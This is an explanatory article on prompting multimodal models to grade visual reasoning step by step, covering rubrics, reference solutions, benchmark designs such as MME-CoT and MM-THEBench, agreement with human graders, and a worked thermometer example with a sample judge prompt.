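# Multimodal models as judges of step-by-step visual reasoning

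## What does it mean to grade visual reasoning step by step?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. It answers questions about images such as photographs, charts and geometry diagrams, and on harder questions it usually writes out its reasoning first. Many tests compare only the final answer with the correct one. Step-by-step grading also checks the reasoning. A grader divides the written solution into reasoning steps short enough to grade separately and marks each one.

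The grader may be a person, but often it is a second model. Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProJudge*, describe prompting multimodal models for this work as common practice. A model in that role is a judge: researchers prompt it to grade another model's output, normally without training it for the particular task. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a formula:

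E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to grade, C is the surrounding prompt, and ⊕ joins them into one input. The language model P generates the evaluation E from that input, as a score, a label or a sentence. For visual reasoning, x contains the image, the question and the steps. C contains the rubric, which is the fixed set of written criteria and the scale the judge must apply. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance and coherence among the properties these criteria typically cover. The prompt often also includes a reference, which is a correct answer or a worked solution. Since E is generated text, like the solution, a judge can misread an image or get a fact wrong just as the model it grades can.

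### A thermometer and two solutions

Suppose a photo shows a thermometer in water at sea level. The thermometer reads 80 °C, and the question is whether the water is at its boiling point. Water at sea level boils at 100 °C, so the correct answer is no. Two models each write a solution in three steps.

Solution A: (1) the thermometer reads 90 °C; (2) water boils at 90 °C; (3) so yes, the water is at its boiling point.

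Solution B: (1) the thermometer reads 90 °C; (2) water boils at 100 °C; (3) so no, the water is not at its boiling point.

The first step of Solution A fails on visual grounding, which is whether a step describes the image correctly. The second step fails on factual accuracy, which is whether the outside knowledge a step uses is true. The photo doesn't show the boiling point of water, so the grader has to know it or find it in the reference.

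The third step is awkward to grade because its conclusion is false but still follows. If the thermometer did read 90 °C and water did boil at 90 °C, the water would be at its boiling point. The step therefore passes on logical coherence, which is whether a step follows from the earlier steps and the question.

| Step | Visual grounding | Factual accuracy | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: reads 90 °C | fails | – | – |
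| A2: boils at 90 °C | – | fails | – |
| A3: so yes | – | – | passes |
| B1: reads 90 °C | fails | – | – |
| B2: boils at 100 °C | – | passes | – |
| B3: so no | – | – | passes |

The dashes mark criteria that don't apply to a step. A perception step, such as step 1, reports something seen in the image. An inference step, such as step 3, draws a conclusion from what has already been said. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a similar division. Its judge classifies each step as perception or reasoning, then checks only the perception steps against the image, on the grounds that only those steps make claims about it. Step 2 of solution A, which gives a false boiling point, is neither seen nor inferred. The judge would class it as reasoning and miss the error, because the method measures only faithfulness to the image.

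Many graders give each step one overall label instead. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that contain no reasoning or add no information. A single label is simpler and is enough for some purposes. However, all three steps of solution A would probably be labeled negative, and a developer could not tell from the labels whether the model needs to perceive images more accurately or needs better knowledge. Step 3 would also count against the model's logic, even though the logic in that step was fine.

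### Why a right answer does not certify the steps

Solution B's thermometer reading is ten degrees off, but its final answer is still correct because any reading below 100 °C leads to "no". If the question were how far the water is below its boiling point, the same misreading would give 10 degrees instead of the correct 20.

An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. It gives solution A nothing and solution B full marks, so a model trained on it would get full credit despite misreading the thermometer. A process reward model (PRM) is instead trained to score each reasoning step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgments, notes that the labels used to train a PRM record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. An accurate PRM would score B's first step low and the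 other two high. Developers train a PRM on steps labelled by people or by a judge, whereas a judge works from its prompt.

Whether grading each step is worth the extra effort depends on what the user needs. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues distinguished final-answer error from trace error, which is error in the written reasoning. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Solution B is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the water is boiling, but not for someone who copies its temperature into a laboratory notebook. The problem also affects the automatic marking of mathematics, where checking seems easiest. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues point out that a program comparing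 final answers will misgrade a solution that reaches the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

Cases like solution B are not rare. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined solutions to diagram problems by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. On the version of the problems with the fullest text, 15.3% of solutions combined a correct answer with partly or wholly incorrect reasoning. This figure is rough because GPT-4V also graded the solutions, and it could misread the same line when grading as it had when solving. Uppaal and colleagues show examples of another model giving correct answers after inventing visual details and wrong answers after describing the image accurately. They found that a model's final-answer accuracy corresponded only weakly to how faithful its reasoning was to the image.

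Uppaal and colleagues also describe a limit of step grading. A model may reach its answer by a shortcut, such as relying on patterns in the question's wording, and then write the steps to justify it. Grades on the steps measure whether the text is true and coherent, but not whether it caused the answer.

### From human graders to model judges

At first, people graded steps by hand. For PRM800K, a public dataset of text-only mathematics, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Because human feedback was so expensive, they used a large process reward model (PRM) in place of human labellers for some comparisons.

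Wang and colleagues report what human labels cost for VisualProcessBench, a test set of 2,866 solutions to visual problems with 26,950 steps in all. Thirteen people with at least a university degree worked for three days, at about $37 per person per day. That comes to roughly $1,440, or five cents a step, which is affordable for a test set that researchers build once. The same team's training set is much larger, with about 2 million steps. At the annotators' pace of about 690 steps per person per day, labeling it would have taken around 2,900 working days and cost about $107,000. A developer who wants new grades for every version of a model would have to pay a similar amount each time.

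Length adds to the difficulty. The solutions that Ai and colleagues collected for science problems average 20.8 steps, and the longest has 470. A person grading one has to keep track of the image, the question and everything derived so far.

Gu and colleagues describe older automatic metrics for translations and summaries, which count the words that a text shares with a reference. These metrics take little compute, but they suit this task badly because two correct solutions to a geometry problem can share very few words, while solutions A and B above differ in only a few.

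Researchers first tried using language models instead of human graders to evaluate text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and studied whether GPT-4 could replace it. They had models compare two chatbot replies, score a single reply, or grade with a reference answer provided. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

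That result made model judges respectable, but it concerned which reply people prefer. The same study's results on mathematics were much less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weaker models, and showed it the answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer had misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate run, then putting that solution in the prompt as a reference, cut them to 3. The sample is tiny, but the size of the drop helps explain why nearly all later visual judges had a reference to work from.

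Three benchmarks brought the method to images in 2024, all with GPT-4V as the judge of steps. In MathVerse, Zhang and colleagues split the work in two. The text-only GPT-4 first extracted the key steps from a solution, without access to the question, the diagram or the correct answer, so that its own idea of the solution would not colour the extraction. GPT-4V then received the steps along with all three and marked each step 1 or 0. The total was

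score = 0.7 × (average mark of the steps) + 0.3 × (mark of the final answer)

If steps 1 and 2 of the thermometer solutions count as the intermediate steps and step 3 as the answer, a judge that marks correctly gives solution A a score of 0 and solution B a score of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. An outcome reward would give B the full 1. Sound steps that end in a wrong answer also earn partial credit. GPT-4V's own overall result rose from 39.4 on final answers alone to 54.4 with step scoring.

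In *OlympicArena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) graded solutions to 96 science olympiad problems step by step. GPT-4 rewrote the model's solution and the reference solution as lists of steps, and GPT-4V scored each of the model's steps from 0 to 1. They reported 83% agreement with people on a sample. Models often scored higher on their steps than on their answers, and errors clustered towards the end of solutions.

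The third benchmark, *MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4V as a judge to diagnose errors in solutions to middle-school problems. GPT-4V compared each solution with a worked reference, located the first error and classified it. Misreading the diagram accounted for more than half of all errors, which is a good reason to give visual grounding its own criterion. Because the method stops at the first error, it would report the misread thermometer in solution A but not the false boiling point. GPT-4V also did not always find the first error. In one published example, it named a false claim about similar triangles, although a wrong ratio appeared earlier in the solution. Sun and colleagues estimated that the judge failed to identify about 9% of errors correctly.

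The error types in these studies roughly match the three criteria. Zhang and colleagues counted visual perception, knowledge and reasoning errors, which correspond to grounding, factual accuracy and coherence, and added a fourth type, calculation errors. MM-MATH fits the criteria less closely because its "reasoning error" category includes both errors of logic (faulty deductions) and errors of knowledge (misused theorems).

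Other groups soon adopted the MathVerse procedure. *Improving Multimodal LLMs Ability In Geometry Problem Solving, Reasoning, And Multistep Scoring* (2024) follows it closely, using a prepared template of key steps for each problem and Google's Gemini Pro instead of GPT-4V.

Researchers were using multimodal models to find errors that such models make themselves, most commonly misreading the image. GPT-4V, for example, sometimes failed to recognise elements in graphs of functions, so Zhang and colleagues had to supply extra written information before it could grade those problems. Ai and colleagues built ProJudgeBench, a set of human-labelled steps, to measure how reliable model-based judges are. Researchers still use human graders as the standard for testing automatic ones. In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measured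 its new step evaluator against the labels that Wang and colleagues' thirteen annotators had produced in three days.

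## How is a judge prompted to grade each step against a rubric?

To grade each step of a solution, a developer splits the solution into steps, decides what the judge will see, writes the criteria and scale, sets the format of the verdicts, and combines the verdicts into a score. Each of these choices changes what the score means. For example, a low "hallucination" score can come from a judge that was never shown the image.

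Five benchmarks take different approaches. *ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had multimodal models score the steps of several solutions to a question and used the scores to pick the best one. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) introduced VRC-Bench, which has over 1,000 visual questions and 4,173 reference steps that people checked. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions with key steps, which a solution must contain to reach the correct answer. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) graded the long "thinking" text that reasoning models write before they answer. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) graded agents, which are models that call outside tools such as web search.

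### Splitting the solution

Splitting is easy when the model has numbered its steps, but thinking text is harder to split because it can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) with no fixed structure. Huang and colleagues report that prompting a reasoning model to lay out its thinking in steps does not work reliably, so they had the judge split the text before grading it. The judge had to keep the original wording, including mistakes and self-corrections, and start a new step wherever the text began a new observation, inference, action or reflection. It kept remarks such as "Let me think" with the step that followed. When the text was too long for the judge to read at once, they first cut it at words such as "Wait".

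Jiang and colleagues had their judge, GPT-4o, rewrite each solution as at most 40 smaller steps, each with one conclusion. GPT-4o also labelled each step as an image observation (a perception step), a logical inference (an inference step) or background information, which covers outside knowledge and restatements of the question.

How finely the judge divides a solution into steps affects the score. In one published example, a model uses similar triangles to find the side of a triangle. GPT-4o, the judge, counted eight inference steps, all correct, five of which were successive manipulations of one equation. If one of the eight had been wrong, the model would have lost an eighth of the marks. If the judge had merged the five manipulations into one step, leaving four in total, a wrong step would have lost it a quarter.

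The labels can also be inconsistent. Given the same photo, two models each wrote that a puppy was not sticking out its tongue. GPT-4o labelled the statement an inference in one solution and an image observation in the other. If a rubric checks only perception steps against the image, it will miss any that are mislabelled as inferences.

### What the judge receives

Tu and colleagues gave their judges the question and the solution steps but no correct answer. They used the judge's scores to choose one of 16 solutions sampled from GPT-4o for each question, which is only necessary when the correct answer is unknown.

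The other benchmarks supply a reference. *LlamaV-o1* argues that without one, a solution whose steps come in a sensible order can score highly even if a small error has derailed it. Jiang and colleagues add that many visual questions are too hard for the judge itself. In their results, GPT-4o answered only 40.6% of their reasoning questions correctly when it wrote out its steps, so without a reference it would mostly have been grading solutions to questions it gets wrong.

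The correct answer alone gives a judge little to check the steps against. In the thermometer example, the answer "no" would not reveal the misreading in solution B, but a reference step that gives the reading as 80 °C would. VRC-Bench, MME-CoT and MM-THEBench all supply such steps. In each case, a strong model drafted the steps and people corrected them. The people checking VRC-Bench changed more than a quarter of the data, and checking the MM-THEBench drafts took about 120 hours of work.

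Using a model to draft the reference steps may favour that model. GPT-4o drafted the steps for VRC-Bench, and it ranked first of ten models on step scores but fourth on final answers. It also drafted material for MME-CoT, where it ranked first of fourteen at covering the key steps and third on final answers to reasoning questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps for MM-THEBench, where it ranked first of fourteen on matching them and third on answers. These are strong models, so they may write more complete solutions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models with long thinking text skip steps but still reach correct answers. But a model's steps are probably also more likely to match a reference that solves the problem the way the model usually does. Huang and colleagues treat Gemini's result as a check on their annotations, not as evidence that it reasons better.

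A judge that grades against a reference can also penalise a correct solution that uses a different method. To limit this, Jiang and colleagues asked annotators to write out every possible method and compared each solution with the method it matched best.

For agents, the reference has to include actions. Ashraf and colleagues write each reference step as a triple (t, a, r), where t is the tool, a is its input and r is the result. The thermometer reading might become (OCR, the photo, 80 °C), where OCR is a tool that reads text in images. With this record, a grader can tell whether an agent chose the wrong tool or misused the right one.

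The judge also needs to see the earlier steps, at least to grade logical coherence. For example, "So no, the water is not at its boiling point" follows from a reading of 90 °C and a boiling point of 100 °C, but the judge can't tell that from the sentence alone. The ViLBench template has one slot for the text to grade and includes a warning that the text may be an incomplete part of the reasoning. A developer who reuses the template should fill the slot with the whole solution so far and specify which step to grade.

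### Judges that never see the image

The main text of *LlamaV-o1* names GPT-4o as the judge for VRC-Bench, but the published code calls the smaller GPT-4o-mini and sends it only the question, reference and solution as text. Huang and colleagues also give their judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, only text. The MME-CoT template has slots for the question, solution, correct answer and annotations, but not for the image.

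The VRC-Bench rubric uses "hallucination" more narrowly than its usual sense of something a model has made up. It defines the term as irrelevant or invented steps "not aligned with the source", and the source is the written reference. Suppose a solution adds that the thermometer contains red liquid, which the reference doesn't mention. The judge can't tell whether the liquid is red, so it may mark a true detail as invented or accept a false one.

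MM-THEBench has the same difficulty. For every question, its judge must assess, among other things, whether the reasoning uses the image or video information accurately. It can check this only as far as the reference describes the image. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding two multimodal judges for perception.

One advantage of a text-only judge is that it cannot misread the image, which is a serious risk when a judge is no better at seeing than the model it grades. People do the hardest perceptual work once, when they check the reference. Text-only judges are also cheap to run. Huang and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B partly because a laboratory can run it on its own computers, so other groups can repeat the grading without depending on a company's service.

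The method loses more when the solution describes more of the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5, to grade answers about images and videos, and the inputs it lists for the judge are all text. The judge grades only final answers, and a short reference can cover most of what matters in a final answer. A long chain of steps mentions many more details, some of which the reference will omit.

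A written reference also helps only if the judge applies it strictly. In one MME-CoT example, the question is which of two dishes is healthier. The annotators described one dish as roasted chicken, but the model QVQ-72B called it roasted potatoes. The rubric requires the key elements of an observation to match the reference, yet the judge, GPT-4o, passed all five steps it graded.

### Criteria and scales

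The false claim in solution A that water boils at 90 °C shows how differently the rubrics treat a single error.

| Benchmark | Reference | What gets a mark | Effect of "water boils at 90 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBench (Tu and colleagues) | none | each step, from 1 to 5 | lowers the step's only score |
| VRC-Bench (*LlamaV-o1*) | worked solution | the whole solution, ten scores from 1 to 10 | lowers scores for faithfulness, without pointing to step 2 |
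| MME-CoT (Jiang and colleagues) | key steps and image descriptions | each step, one of four labels | none, because background information gets no grade |
| MM-THEBench (Huang and colleagues) | worked steps | each rubric item, yes or no | fails an item on the boiling point, if there is one |

ViLBench has the simplest rubric, with one score covering relevance, coherence, accuracy and clarity. A step gets a 5 if it is highly relevant, accurate, detailed and exceptionally clear, and a 1 if it is irrelevant or nonsensical. The misreading "the thermometer reads 90 °C" fits none of the levels well because it is perfectly relevant and clear but false. A judge might give it a 2 because the description of that level includes major errors, or a 3 because the step is good in other ways. A reader could not tell from the score which criterion had lowered it.

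Many of VRC-Bench's separate criteria overlap. *LlamaV-o1* adapted them from ROSCOE, a set of measures for reasoning in text. Faithfulness-Step, Semantic Coverage and Reasoning Alignment all measure how closely the solution follows the reference. Informativeness and Missing Step both measure what it leaves out, and Repetition and Redundancy both penalise padding. Faithfulness-Token covers the details within steps, Hallucination covers invented steps, and Commonsense covers missing everyday reasoning. The judge scores the whole solution on each criterion, even those with names like Faithfulness-Step, so a low score doesn't identify the faulty step.

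In MME-CoT, the judge labels a step "Match" if it agrees with the reference, "Reasonable" if it is valid but absent from the reference, and "Wrong" if it is invalid or contradicts the reference. Background information gets "N/A". The "Reasonable" label keeps models from being penalized for correct steps that the annotators did not think of. MM-THEBench matches steps to the reference without such a label, so extra steps count against a model even if they are true. Between 17% and 40% of models' steps passed in MM-THEBench, compared with 51% to 92% in MME-CoT. The models and questions differed, so the label explains only part of the gap.

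MME-CoT leaves background information ungraded, which matters less than it would in other benchmarks because MME-CoT excludes questions that need specialised knowledge. The same omission would be serious in a test of medical images or chemistry diagrams.

The MM-THEBench rubric is the most specific. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about six yes-or-no items from the checked reference steps. Each item has a point value and tests knowledge, perception or reasoning, which correspond closely to factual accuracy, visual grounding and logical coherence. For the thermometer example, a perception item might be "Does the model read the thermometer as 80 °C?" The judge answers and lists the steps it used as evidence. If the answer is no, it also records whether the cause was a hallucination. Solution B would fail this item because of a hallucination in step 1. A solution that never mentioned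 the reading would also fail, but the judge would not record a hallucination.

MiniCPM-4.5V earned only 53% of the perception points but scored 90 out of 100 for freedom from hallucination. By the judge's scoring, it lost points mostly by leaving things out. However, a judge without the image can detect a missing observation more easily than a false one, so the hallucination score may be too high.

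Every question's rubric also includes three general items: accurate use of the image or video (6 points), coherence without gaps (8) and enough reasoning to support the answer (9). The specific items total 29.4 points on average, so the general ones make up more than two-fifths of the score. They are also vaguer, which reduces the benefit of writing specific items.

Ashraf and colleagues score each step's grounding, correctness and coherence separately, along with the agent's use of tools. Separate scores help a developer who needs to know what to fix.

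The choice between a binary and a graded scale depends on the purpose. Binary marks are easier to check, because two people can quickly settle whether a thermometer reads 80 °C. But they do not record the size of an error, so readings of 81 °C and 20 °C both fail. A graded scale can record that difference, and it produces fewer ties when the aim is to rank solutions. However, more levels do not necessarily provide more information. VRC-Bench describes its levels in pairs, so a 9 and a 10 have the same description and the judge has to choose between them without guidance from the rubric.

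Splitting a criterion into several binary items recovers some of the detail that a single binary score loses, since a worse solution fails more items. Guo and colleagues do this for final answers, with 723 items across 522 tasks, and count an answer as correct only if it meets every item. For most step grading, a few binary criteria per step seem the better default. VisualPRM's positive, neutral and negative labels are a reasonable compromise where many steps add nothing.

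### The form of the verdict

Developers usually ask the judge for JSON, a text format that a program can read. The VRC-Bench prompt includes a warning that a single change in the output "will crash whole system", and the code also enforces a fixed list of fields. Every field is a number, so the judge can't include an explanation.

Leaving out the explanation saves money but probably makes the scores less accurate. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence a score only if it comes before the score. The strongest evidence here is the small test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong mathematics answers when it solved the problem before grading. However, solving a problem involves more than explaining a score, and the test included no images. An explanation after the score can still help a person check the verdict, but it may only justify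 a number the judge has already given.

Published prompts do not always put the explanation before the score. Tu and colleagues instruct the judge to score first and then explain, but their sample response gives the explanation first. Jiang and colleagues place the premise and conclusion of each step before the label, so the judge restates each inference before grading it. Order matters less for judges that reason before answering. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, so it could reason about an item before producing any JSON.

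The judge can grade all the steps in one call or one at a time. Jiang and colleagues used one call per solution. This uses little compute and lets the judge see how the steps connect, but one misreading of the image can spoil every verdict. The limit of 40 steps would also cut off the longest solutions in ProJudge. Tu and colleagues scored steps individually, which would take about 21 calls for a ProJudge solution of average length, each with the image attached. Huang and colleagues used an intermediate approach for matching, in which each call contained one reference step and all the model's steps, or a group of them if the text was too long. A single call is sensible for short solutions. Grading a few steps per call, with the earlier steps included, works better for long ones because it uses less compute than grading each step separately and the judge doesn't have to track everything at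 once.

### Combining the marks

Averaging is the most common way to combine marks, but it can hide large differences between them. The VRC-Bench prompt contains a sample output for a very poor solution, with a score of 1 on eight metrics and 9 on Repetition and Redundancy. The average is 2.6, which is 1.6 points above the minimum, because the solution is concise.

The same prompt has the judge average its own scores, which a program should do instead. The prompt's own example gets the average wrong, giving an overall score of 8.65 when its ten scores average 8.45.

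Tu and colleagues tested which steps to include in the average. On two benchmarks, averaging the last two step scores selected better solutions than using only the final step, by 0.41 and 0.57 percentage points. Averaging all the steps did worse than averaging the last two or four. The gains are small, and for visual questions the method can miss errors in reading the image, which models often describe at the start. If a judge gave the steps of solution B scores of 2, 5 and 5, the average of all three would be 4. The average of the last two would be a perfect 5, because it leaves out the step that misread the thermometer.

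Jiang and colleagues calculate two proportions and combine them:

precision = correct steps / graded steps

recall = key steps found in the solution / all key steps

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a solution contains false steps, and recall falls when it leaves out necessary ones. Suppose the key steps for the thermometer are that it reads 80 °C and that the water is not at its boiling point. Solution B has two graded steps, since the boiling point counts as background. Its reading is wrong and its conclusion matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Solution A scores zero. Its last step follows from the earlier ones, but under the rubric, an unmatched inference is wrong if its premises contradict the reference. The misreading therefore leads to both a perception error and a logic error.

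### A sample prompt

The prompt below is for solution A. It includes a reference and separate pass-or-fail criteria, and the judge grades all three steps in one call. The developer attaches the photo to the same message.

```
Grade each step of a solution to a question about the attached image.

QUESTION
The photo shows a thermometer in water at sea level.
Is the water at its boiling point?

REFERENCE
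The thermometer reads 80 °C.
Water boils at 100 °C at sea level.
The answer is no.

SOLUTION
1. The thermometer reads 90 °C.
2. Water boils at 90 °C.
3. So yes, the water is at its boiling point.

The prompt tells the judge to grade each step on three criteria. For `visual_grounding`, the judge checks whether what the step says about the image is true. For `factual_accuracy`, it checks whether the outside knowledge in the step is true. For `logical_coherence`, it checks whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps. For this last criterion only, the judge treats the earlier steps as true, even if they are false.

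A grading prompt can instruct the judge to write one sentence of evidence for each step, then mark each rubric criterion "pass", "fail" or "n/a", using "n/a" when the step makes no claim of that kind. The judge marks an error only in the step that introduces it and does not give an overall score. It looks at the image as well as the reference, because a step can be correct even if the reference does not mention it. If the image contradicts the reference, the judge sets "reference_conflict" to true and grades by the image.

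Return only JSON with these fields:
{"steps": [{"id": number, "evidence": text,
  "visual_grounding": mark, "factual_accuracy": mark,
  "logical_coherence": mark}],
 "reference_conflict": true or false}
```

A good judge would return:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {
      "id": 1,
      "evidence": "The thermometer in the photo reads 80 °C, not 90 °C.",
      "visual_grounding": "fail",
      "factual_accuracy": "n/a",
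      "logical_coherence": "n/a"
    },
    {
      "id": 2,
      "evidence": "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level.",
      "visual_grounding": "n/a",
      "factual_accuracy": "fail",
      "logical_coherence": "n/a"
    },
    {
      "id": 3,
      "evidence": "If steps 1 and 2 were true, the water would be at its boiling point.",
      "visual_grounding": "n/a",
      "factual_accuracy": "n/a",
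      "logical_coherence": "pass"
    }
  ],
  "reference_conflict": false
}
```

Solution B gets the same marks, except that step 2 passes on factual accuracy. A program can then calculate a pass rate for each criterion over many solutions, ignoring the "n/a" marks.

The reference in the prompt states the thermometer reading, so a judge could copy "80 °C" into the evidence without looking at the photo, and the output would not reveal this. To check for this, the developer can delete that line from the reference and run the prompt again. A judge that reads the thermometer in the photo should still mark step 1 as failed.

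## How does a judge check a step against the image?

Only perception steps make claims about the image, so a judge of visual grounding has to sort the steps by type before grading them. For example, the thermometer photo contains nothing to compare with the step "so no, the water is not at its boiling point," and any visual grounding grade for that step would be meaningless.

Some sentences contain both a reading of the image and a conclusion, such as "Since the thermometer reads only 90 °C, the water is not boiling." The prompt that Uppaal and colleagues published allows only one type per sentence, and a judge could defend either label here, so it is safer to split such sentences before labeling them.

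Some verifiers don't sort the steps first. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) describes three prompted copies of one small model that each grade every step. One of them grades whether the image confirms what the step mentions. *VERDICT* (2026) also uses a separate visual agent, which returns a support score from 0 to 1. It is unclear how such an agent should score "water boils at 100 °C", since a low score would penalise a true statement because the image doesn't show it.

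### Describe, sort and check

The method of Uppaal and colleagues needs no reference and no training. The judge receives the image, the question and the solution, then works in four stages:

1. It briefly describes the image.
2. It splits the solution into sentences.
3. It labels each sentence as perception or reasoning.
4. It marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

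A program then calculates the unfaithful perception rate (UPR) over the whole dataset:

UPR = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

Solutions A and B in the thermometer example each contain one perception step, and both misread the thermometer, so their UPR is 100%.

The description in the first stage should help the judge base its later verdicts on what it sees. However, the published prompt puts the solution in the same message, so the judge already has "90 °C" when it describes the thermometer and may repeat the error. A developer could avoid this by requesting the description in a separate call that contains only the image.

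### The comparison with human graders

To test the judges, Uppaal and colleagues drew 300 questions from MMEvalPro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, taking 100 each from its general academic, science and mathematics parts. A 7-billion-parameter model called ThinkLite-VL wrote the solutions, which averaged 5.7 steps. Two of the researchers counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in each solution. One counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per solution and the other 3.4, and both counted an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps.

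The team compared these counts with the judges' counts using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

Here the variance of interest is the true variation in the number of unfaithful steps between solutions, and the unwanted variance comes from graders giving different counts for the same solution. A value near 1 means the graders' disagreements are small compared with the differences between solutions.

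Uppaal and colleagues used ICC(3,1), a version of the intraclass correlation that measures consistency and ignores any constant difference between graders. Suppose a person counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 unfaithful steps in four solutions, and a judge counts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ICC(3,1) is a perfect 1, although the judge counts one step too many in every solution. The version for absolute agreement would give 0.77.

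| Judge | ICC for unfaithful steps | ICC for perception steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, was much better at sorting steps than at checking them. Part of the gap probably comes from the measure, the ICC. Long solutions contain more perception steps than short ones, so the counts vary widely and a small miscount hardly lowers the ICC. Unfaithful steps are rare, so their counts vary less and the same miscount lowers the ICC more.

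Uppaal and colleagues treat reliability values above 0.6 as acceptable, citing a guideline by Koo and Li. According to the *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, that guideline classes values from 0.5 to 0.75 as only moderate reliability. Claude 4 Sonnet's value for unfaithful steps on the science questions was 0.56, near the bottom of that range.

The comparison also uses totals rather than individual verdicts. If a person marks only step 1 as unfaithful and the judge marks only step 4, this counts as perfect agreement because each found one unfaithful step. The study therefore supports using the judge to compare models' error rates. It is weaker evidence that the judge can identify which steps are unfaithful, which a developer needs to know to correct them.

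Changing the prompt made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet's ICC for unfaithful steps was 0.66 without the image description, 0.69 with it, and 0.65 when the judge was also asked to justify each label. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the justifications made the task too complex. They give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance, but the result is a reason to test whether asking for justifications helps before relying on it. They also tried giving the judge the coordinates of objects in the image, but dropped the idea because the object detector made too many mistakes.

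### Rewriting the steps that fail

The same check can run while a model is still answering. In Uppaal and colleagues' correction method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first perception step that gets a relevant detail wrong. The model that wrote the solution then rewrites only that step, in up to three attempts, and continues from there. In the thermometer example, the model would reread the thermometer before drawing its conclusion.

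| Model and benchmark | UPR, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

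The fall in UPR is less impressive than it looks because one Claude model decided which rewrites to accept and another, Claude 4 Sonnet, measured the result. The two models may miss the same errors, which would then count as faithful. Final-answer accuracy is a more independent test because it is measured against known correct answers. It rose in five of the six cases and fell by three points in the other.

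The model also failed to correct many steps. Of 5,532 steps that the detector flagged, the model fixed 38% on the first attempt and 60% within three. Uppaal and colleagues think that in the remaining cases the model probably could not see the detail well enough to describe it.

The method depends on a strong detector. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, UPR on MMVP still fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below ThinkLite-VL's 35.0% without correction. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, UPR fell only to 6.5%, as one would expect if a model that misreads a thermometer usually misreads it again when checking.

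### Declaring the visual facts

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding the Score* that a low score from a process reward model may mean either that the step is wrong or that the model misread the image. Their method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), separates the two cases by checking the visual facts a solution relies on.

The model that writes the solution must state, next to each step, the visual fact the step depends on, or write "null" if there is none. The solver, rather than the judge, therefore identifies which steps depend on the image. A separate model, the extractor, receives only the image and the question and lists visual facts, such as measurements, relations between shapes and how the parts of a figure fit together. It gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1. The extractor runs once per question, and its list can be used to check every step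 of every candidate solution.

A program then compares each declared fact with the list and gives it a support score p. For a number, p equals the extractor's confidence if the two values differ by less than 15% of the declared value, and 0 if they differ by more or if the list has no matching entry. A declaration too vague to parse gets 0.5. For M declared facts, the reliability of the whole solution is roughly the geometric mean of their support scores:

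r = exp[(1/M) × Σ log(p + 0.000001)]

The small constant prevents a logarithm of zero. Reliability then sets a gate, α, between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

An evaluator separately estimates the probability u that each step is correct, which gives the step a base reward of 2u − 1, from −1 to 1. The program multiplies this reward by α only if the step declared a visual fact. To rank solutions, the program rescales each solution's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and takes their geometric mean.

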